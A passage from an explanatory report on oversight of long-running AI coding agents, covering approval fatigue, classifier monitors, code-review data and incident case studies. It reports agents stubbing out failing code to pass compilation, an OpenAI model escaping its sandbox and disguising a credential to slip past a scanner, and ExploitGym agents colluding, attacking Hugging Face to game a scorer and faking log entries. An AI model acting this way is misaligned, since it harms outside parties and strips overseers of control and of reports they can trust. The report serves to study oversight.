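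The last sentence of the stronger goal forbids the agent from repairing any of the 42 tests. If one of them is wrong, the agent can't meet the goal as written and has to hand the decision about changing the test back to the developer.

### Limits that bring a person back

A limit gives someone a real chance to redirect the work if the agent waits for them before it does serious harm and they have enough information to judge what it has done. Many limits meet only part of that standard:

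| Limit | What happens | Chance to redirect the work |
|---|---|---|
| Codex token budget | The agent summarises its progress and the goal stops | Yes, at a point determined by spending |
| Hermes turn budget | The goal pauses until the user resumes it | Yes, after 20 automatic turns by default |
| Three idle check-ins in Claude Code | No more check-ins until the user sends a prompt | Only while background work delays the goal |
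| Claude Code usage limit | The goal pauses, but may resume when the limit resets | Not if it resumes by itself |
| Seven-day expiry of a recurring Claude Code loop | The recurring task ends | Little, because it may run unattended all week |
| Priority for the user's messages | The user's message goes ahead of the next automatic turn | Yes, if someone is watching |
| A stated reason to stop and report | The agent hands back the decision | Yes, if the agent recognises the situation |

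Budgets work well for preventing waste. Lulla and colleagues cite a report of a loop for repairing failed builds that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. A modest limit would have stopped it much sooner. But a step that uses little of the budget can still do a lot of harm. In the checkout example, the agent delayed the customers' receipts in its fifth turn, well within a 20-turn budget, and deleting a database can take a single short command.

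A pause also achieves little if the user resumes without reading anything. In Hermes, each resume resets the turn counter to zero, so a user who resumes after every pause can keep the goal running indefinitely.

A stop condition can bring a person back when a decision is needed, instead of after a fixed amount of work. In one of Vaughan's sample goals, the agent moves a project's sign-in code to a new framework but must stop and report if the move requires changing the database's structure. The developer can then refuse the change before the agent touches any data. This works only if the agent notices that the condition applies, so for a change that nobody could undo, it would be safer to deny the agent access to the live database as well.

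Osmani recently almost missed such a chance. He asked an agent to study competing products and prepare changes to fill the gaps in his own, but to keep them on his computer. The agent stopped there, as instructed. He read its research but didn't look closely at the code, and nearly published some of the changes before he realised that they would make the product more complicated for little gain.

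## How often do people review what the agent does?

A usage log of Osmani's run might show that he approved the agent's actions and never interrupted it, but not how closely he looked at the code.

People can supervise an agent by approving an action before it runs, by interrupting a run, or by reviewing the result. Discussions of oversight often treat a figure for one of these as if it covered the others. Approvals are easy to count because each one takes a click, but a person can click without reading. An interruption means somebody was paying attention at that moment, though they may have missed everything before it. Review means inspecting the work closely enough to be able to reject it. That happens mostly in a person's head, so researchers have to infer it from traces such as comments on the code.

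By default, AutoGPT, the first well-known loop, asked the user to authorise its actions. Its continuous mode removed that step. The user guide warns that this mode is "NOT recommended" because the program may run forever or do things the user wouldn't normally authorise. Users could set a maximum number of passes for continuous mode.

When a user switches GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, to autopilot mode, a menu marks enabling all permissions as the recommended option. The agent can then act without asking for approval. A user who keeps limited permissions won't see approval requests either, because the tool automatically denies any action that would need one. GitHub suggests that users can check on progress periodically, but its guide has no figures on how many do.

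### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The main source of usage figures is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which used two datasets. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and time each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. For agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API, which lets outside software call its models, the researchers could see only individual tool calls. They sampled 998,481 of these and had Claude estimate from the surrounding text whether a person was involved.

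| What Anthropic measured | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length that one in 1,000 exceeds (99.9th percentile) | Turn | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 in early January 2026 |
| Full auto-approve | Session | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Interruption by the user | Turn | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
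| Some human involvement | API tool call | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones, 73% overall |

A user can easily sit through a 45-second turn, so unattended work would be a concern only in the rare long turns. These lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that the increase came partly from users learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. This may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

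Under full auto-approve, Claude ran without any manual approval. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may only reflect people eventually changing that setting.

Anthropic sees the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring, but The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that these users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91 turns in 100 still ran without an interruption.

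Users also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 per cent, they wanted to take the next step themselves. A rise in interruptions could therefore include many cases where nobody had noticed a mistake.

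The API figures are harder to interpret. A conversation can contain a person's text even when nobody is steering the agent, for example when software has the model moderate a customer's message. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper bounds. The percentages could also be too low, since a customer may review the work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

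All of these people used one provider's models, and Claude assigned the labels for human involvement and task complexity. The figures for turn lengths, approvals and interruptions come only from interactive sessions. The data end in early 2026, before the goal commands appeared, so they mostly describe people who started each turn themselves.

A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

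Claude also wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. Reading that would take ten minutes at 240 words a minute, so few users probably read everything. People who knew their task's subject well had more to read, at 3,200 words per prompt in a typical session, because they got Claude to do more with each instruction.

The follow-up also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Many scheduled and event-driven loops would fall into that category, so neither study can show how often people check a loop that runs by itself.

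### One turn, 180 actions

The percentages in these studies depend heavily on what the researchers count. A 45-minute turn with an action every 15 seconds contains 180 actions, and a 45-second turn at the same rate contains three, but each counts as one turn.

Suppose a developer's agent works at that pace all day. She runs 60 short turns of 45 seconds each, with 180 actions in total, and one 45-minute turn with another 180. She reads the result of every short turn. During those turns she also answers 40 permission prompts, refusing one, and interrupts the agent five times. She runs the long turn on auto-approve during a meeting and never looks at what the agent did.

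| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turns whose result she read | 60 of 61 | 98% |
| Actions in those turns | 180 of 360 | 50% |
| Permission prompts she approved | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Actions she approved one by one | 39 of 360 | 11% |
| Turns she interrupted | 5 of 61 | 8% |

Her employer could truthfully report that she reads the results of 98 per cent of turns, even though she never read the results of half the agent's actions. The approval rate leaves out the long turn because auto-approve was on and she had no prompts to answer.

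A count of interruptions also doesn't measure timing. If she had come back after 30 minutes and stopped the long turn, the agent would already have taken 120 actions. The table would still have gained only one interrupted turn, the same as if she had stopped a short turn at its first action.

Goal commands complicate the count further. Suppose she sets a goal before going home, and the harness starts 40 turns overnight. The day's total is now 101 turns, and her interruption rate falls from 8 to 5 per cent, although she supervised her own turns as before. A researcher could exclude the automatic turns to keep the rate comparable, but the figures would then omit the overnight work.

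Anthropic counted individual tool calls on the API, a method that counts the long turn 180 times. But the company can't reliably link those calls into sessions, so it can't tell whether the calls without a human involved are scattered through many supervised runs or all belong to a few that nobody watched. The second case is more dangerous because mistakes can accumulate for longer before anyone can notice them.

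### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many prompts stop paying close attention to them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 995 of 1,000 requests are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully will approve 99.5 per cent. Someone else could refuse 30 requests and still approve all five dangerous ones. We can't distinguish these reviewers without knowing which requests they should have refused.

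Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Someone who asked for a new feature probably has an opinion about the plan for building it, but may not have one about each of the many shell commands involved.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew which request was dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. That command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

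Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Someone who sets a goal in manual mode may face a similarly long series of prompts, so their approvals are likely to mean least towards the end of the run.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project or customers of their own to protect. A developer who recognised the name of a live database might have read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support changing the product's default. Even so, people would have to be several times more attentive in real work before routinely clicking to approve actions became a dependable safeguard.

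Many users avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules seem to have been broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The 97 per cent approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users had not switched off.

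### A classifier in place of the approver

Auto mode uses a classifier model, instead of a person, to allow or block each action. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its individual and team plans.

Some actions skip the classifier. Anthropic lets Claude read files and search text without a check because neither can change anything. Claude can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can inspect those edits later through version control, which records each change. Running commands, making web requests and creating subagents mostly go to the classifier, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

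For these actions, the classifier first makes a quick pass that leans towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the refusal to Claude with an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user. If it has no way to ask, it ends the run.

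The person therefore gets involved after repeated refusals, rather than before each risky step as in manual mode. The exemption for edits inside the project also leaves people to review those edits afterward instead of approving them beforehand. This makes sense only if someone does review the edits before they matter.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's remarks or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the remarks so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, but a goal evaluator lacks this protection.

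When Claude Code's main agent delegates a task to a subagent, its instruction arrives in the subagent's session as a user message, so the task would look as if a person had authorised it. Anthropic therefore has a classifier check the task at the moment of delegation, while the record still shows that an agent chose it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion.

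### What the miss rates refer to

Anthropic has published several figures for how often the classifier lets a dangerous action through. They come from different tests:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
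| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not stated | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier |

Each percentage is a share of the dangerous actions in that test, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary actions turn out to be dangerous or how likely a run is to end in harm. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 per cent as a rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

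The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to a loop that nobody is attacking, but it is also the least precise. It represents nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed aren't in the set, and the classifier might do better or worse on those.

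In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it.

The classifier was much better than the testers at refusing the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and let through only six that a tester had refused. It raised false alarms on only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

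Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review. Among those that used manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these rates don't show how often such actions happen in everyday use. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

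Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that a classifier is better than having users constantly click to approve actions. He notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

These results support auto mode over permission prompts as people typically use them, which isn't the same as careful review. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action, and recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

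At Anthropic, automated systems now do almost all of this checking. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran, making more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system read the transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

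Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that the second system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If so, the system was reading 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people saw roughly one in a million or fewer of them this way. Employees presumably also read some of their own agents' work, which these figures don't include.

### Reviewing finished work at one company

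Programmers have long checked finished work in a separate step. A developer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague reads them before they merge into the project. The colleague can reject an agent's code even if nobody watched the agent write it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked code review at a medium-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit staff spending on AI tools.

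Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. By the end of that period, the company had labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The tools may not account for all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase from adopting AI and continuing to use it.

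The total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The human reviews also contained less. At the start, a person left a written comment on about 39 per cent of pull requests, but by the end the figure was 21 per cent. Approvals without a comment stayed at around half. Applying those percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the amounts involved:

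| What human reviewers did | Per 100 earlier pull requests | Out of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Left a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |

People at the company did more reviewing than before, but the amount of code that no other person had looked at grew about ninefold. The middle row is the hardest to interpret. A reviewer may read carefully for half an hour and approve without comment, or may comment only to correct a spelling mistake. If review means an inspection that could have led to a rejection, the true share at the end could be anywhere up to 68 per cent.

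The company's basic measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers weren't unusually likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. Quality may not have dropped suddenly because much of the human reviewing had been unnecessary, or because automated reviewers caught the same faults. But merge rates are weak evidence once machines approve some of the work, and a slow increase in code that nobody understands wouldn't show up in reverts within a few months. The researchers had no data on security incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

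AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than the same developer's other pull requests that month. They drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review began. Reviewers at this company therefore don't seem to have reviewed AI code less carefully than other code, but they had much more to read overall.

This evidence comes from one company that was unusually keen on AI, and He and colleagues consider its productivity gain closer to an upper limit than an average. The review problem may be more widespread. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

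### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

Studies of public GitHub projects seem at first to disagree about how much review agent-written code receives. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from AI agents with human ones in the same projects. Most of the agents' pull requests received no review, and other agents wrote most of the reviews that did occur. The people who took part often gave an agent further instructions instead of independently judging its code.

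*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 per cent of merged pull requests written by a person together with an AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of a project's code got such changes merged faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core developers did. The figure doesn't show whether the person who submitted a change had checked it carefully. But if they had left a loop running and trusted its result, nobody else would have caught any mistakes.

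Other studies have found more review activity on agents' code than on human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than human ones, even though all five agents' work merged faster. The paper suggests that reviewers engage more actively with agents' code, and that the faster merges may reflect smaller, more focused changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code.

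Both sets of findings can be true, because an average can rise while most of the work gets no attention. Suppose 79 of 100 agent-written pull requests receive no comments and the other 21 receive three each, for a total of 63. If half of 100 human-written ones receive one comment each, the total is 50. The agents' pull requests would average more comments, but people would have discussed far fewer of them. Extra rounds of review are likewise evidence only about code that somebody chose to review. Some of the comments may also come from software, since Duma and colleagues traced much of the reviewing to other agents.

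*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) has the broadest recent figures. It covers merged pull requests at 224 organisations with public AI projects, and compares early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. It counts a review only if it came from a human other than the pull request's author.

About 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use received such a review, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. A few people who submit many AI-written changes could therefore account for the difference.

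Review was much rarer for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. By the end of the study, people reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of these accounts' pull requests, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate was around 40 per cent. These accounts are probably the closest match in the data to developers who run many loops, but the researchers selected them by volume, and some of their automation may not involve a language model.

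Human comments per 1,000 changed lines also fell, to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted work and to 46 per cent for other work. Part of the second drop could also be due to AI, since the researchers found traces of it in only 17 per cent of pull requests and regard that as a minimum. Comments per line may also have fallen simply because the code had become longer and more repetitive.

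Developers don't report being less careful with AI's work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and they described much the same range of checks for both. But these are self-reports. The approval experiment suggests that attention can fade after dozens of similar requests, and people would find it hard to notice this in themselves.

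### Asking people to explain the work

A person could comment on every change and still not understand the project. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore and that researchers increasingly depend on models to see what is going on. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how often people intervene in their agents' work, but they use it to measure the agents' performance. A user who repeatedly tells an agent that the page still doesn't load has intervened several times without necessarily reading any code.

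They propose testing understanding directly. An auditor would choose an important piece of work at an AI company and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain without help from an AI how the design works, why they chose it and how it can fail. At least one person in the group would need an adequate answer to each important question. If nobody did, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone understood it.

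Auditors wouldn't need to check everything to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of the work would fail, and auditors pick n pieces at random, then:

```
chance of finding at least one failure = 1 - (1 - f)^n

f = 0.25, n = 17:   1 - 0.75^17 = 0.99
f = 0.05, n = 90:   1 - 0.95^90 = 0.99
```

If the people responsible for the work could not handle a quarter of it, 17 audits would almost certainly uncover a failure. If the share were one in twenty, it would take 90 audits. These numbers assume that failures are independent, but one overworked team might account for most of them.

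No company has tried these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading needs practice. They designed the method for AI research labs, where the audits might be worth the effort. A developer with a single loop could still use the basic test. For instance, before accepting the faster checkout, the developer could try to explain, without asking the agent, why the checkout now sends the customer's receipt after the response and what happens if that email fails.

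## What has happened when loops ran for a long time with little review?

In some of the best-documented long runs, engineers at AI companies gave teams of agents a large programming job and published the result. In the others, agents did things nobody had asked for, and the organisation running them later explained what happened.

Neither the successful runs nor the worst ones are a fair sample. The companies behind the successful runs sell the models or tools that did the work, and few people write about a run that produced only useless code after two weeks. The worst runs drew attention because they affected outsiders, and several were tests in which the developers had deliberately switched safeguards off. The cases therefore can't show how often long runs succeed or go wrong, but they do show in detail what people supplied, what the agents chose for themselves, and whether anyone could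 have stopped them.

### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had an unreleased Claude model translate all 535,496 lines between 3 and 14 May. Sumner worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had bought Bun the previous December.

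To prepare, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then wrote a second document on how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both. He wanted a close translation that kept Bun's structure, and he tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

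The work ran as about 50 loops, each for one stage, such as translating files or repairing failed tests. Typically, one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, so the first agent couldn't persuade them to accept it. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and most of the remaining time went on repairs.

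When working on their own, the agents made some bad choices. About two minutes into the full translation, they began running version-control commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work. Sumner had Claude edit the loop to forbid those commands. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders. This let the code compile without fixing the errors. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

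Sumner caught these faults because he spent most of the 11 days reading the loops' output. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the loop instead of correcting the code by hand. He couldn't have read all 1,009,272 lines that the finished change added, since that would have meant reading about 64 lines a minute for 11 days without sleeping. He compared a lot of the old and new code side by side and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences.

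Sumner relied on tests for the rest. Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks on each major operating system, and it worked equally well on either version because it was written in a third language. Before merging the change, he confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped or deleted.

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it was using the Rust version. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year, though he says that in practice they would never have done it.

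The translation also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent used a small number as a placeholder and labelled it as such in a comment, but nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. The tests and the reviewing agents both missed the fault. A person who searched the code for unfinished work might well have found the comment.

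### A compiler written by 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave his agents much more freedom. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes asking 16 of them to write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch, good enough to compile Linux. He ran each in a version of the Ralph loop with no stopping point. In the prompt, he told each agent to divide the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

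With no agent in charge, each one usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem and left a file to show the others that the problem was taken. He gave a few agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' environment. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks on every change. The agents also got stuck when they reached Linux, because compiling it is a single huge task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents did no better than one. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with Claude's compiler. Each agent could then look for bugs in a different set of files.

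The finished compiler has 100,000 lines. It can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces are slower than GCC's, and it relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on an ordinary PC processor. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

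Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations and failed, so closer supervision probably wouldn't have removed them either. Supervision also mattered less for safety here than in most projects, because the agents worked in sealed containers without internet access and nobody was going to depend on the compiler. One agent accidentally shut down its own loop, which did no other harm.

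The experiment still left Carlini uneasy. He used to look for security holes in companies' products, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. He writes that when nobody is present during development, it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

### Cursor's planners and workers

People also designed how the agents coordinated in Cursor's January experiment, in which hundreds of agents wrote a web browser in a week. Cursor's engineers first let the agents coordinate as equals. According to a summary by ZenML, the agents delayed each other while waiting for access to shared work, and they avoided risky tasks. Cursor replaced this design with the hierarchy of planners and workers described earlier, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also built software to prevent chaos among the agents.

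Within that structure, agents chose the tasks and decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Agents in the same programme of experiments also moved a large codebase to a different framework over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000.

This is weaker evidence than the Bun translation, because line counts measure how much the agents wrote, not how good it was, and an experimental browser can be full of faults without harming anyone. But the failed first design is informative, because the agents didn't reorganise themselves when they got in each other's way. Carlini's agents didn't either, and in both projects a person had to notice the pattern and change the arrangement.

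### A result that belonged on Slack

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July, OpenAI describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. A small number of staff were using it under monitoring. In one internal test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, which is the task in a public contest. OpenAI prompted the model to post the results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to a public GitHub repository.

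The model found a real improvement, then followed the contest's instructions for submitting it on GitHub. To reach GitHub, it had to get out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and it spent an hour looking for a way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up on the submission.

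Under OpenAI's own ranking of instructions, a contest's published rules clearly have no authority to override a user's explicit limit. The case resembles the invented library upgrade, in which advice from a web page became a task, except that here the user's instruction directly contradicted the page.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record-holders cited the method, and so did a rival company's model when it took part. The information was harmless, but if it had been a customer's data, OpenAI would have closed the submission too late to keep it private.

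In another run, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It explained this openly in comments to the user. Someone reading those comments as they appeared could have stopped the run, but no single step necessarily looked alarming.

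OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, which it had found to be a weakness, and added a monitor that follows the whole run instead of judging one action at a time. If the monitor detects a possible attempt by the agent to get around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

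OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own assessment of a small group of users.

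### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was much more serious. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software, and had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

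Each agent had one target and one permitted way into it, and under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from each other, but they shared an internal service for installing software, and on 8 July one agent worked out how to leave messages there.

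Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. They spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly ten a minute. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

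Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Their later effort, including the attack, was largely an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

The agents hadn't forgotten their instructions, so this wasn't the kind of goal drift that compaction causes. They discussed the limit at length and put enormous effort into evading it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but took part because they expected the results to help the group.

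Instructions written by models helped the attack grow. One agent took on the role of coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had received work that originated with it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks because others pressed them to do so for the group's benefit. No person wrote any of these requests. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have taken them as instructions, and one researcher told them that training had taught the models to collaborate in certain settings.

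People had several chances to intervene. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The later warnings came closer together:

| Date | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
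| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym | They began to investigate |
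| 20 July | They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible only on the last of these dates. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against*). On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model. It admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

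The records were also difficult to read afterwards. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

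The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. About 7 per cent contained at least one false entry, where an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the false entries found were small experiments. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but a person reading the log would have seen the same false entries.

### Ten runs out of 122

Agents from other companies have behaved in similar ways. Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs of its own hacking tests.

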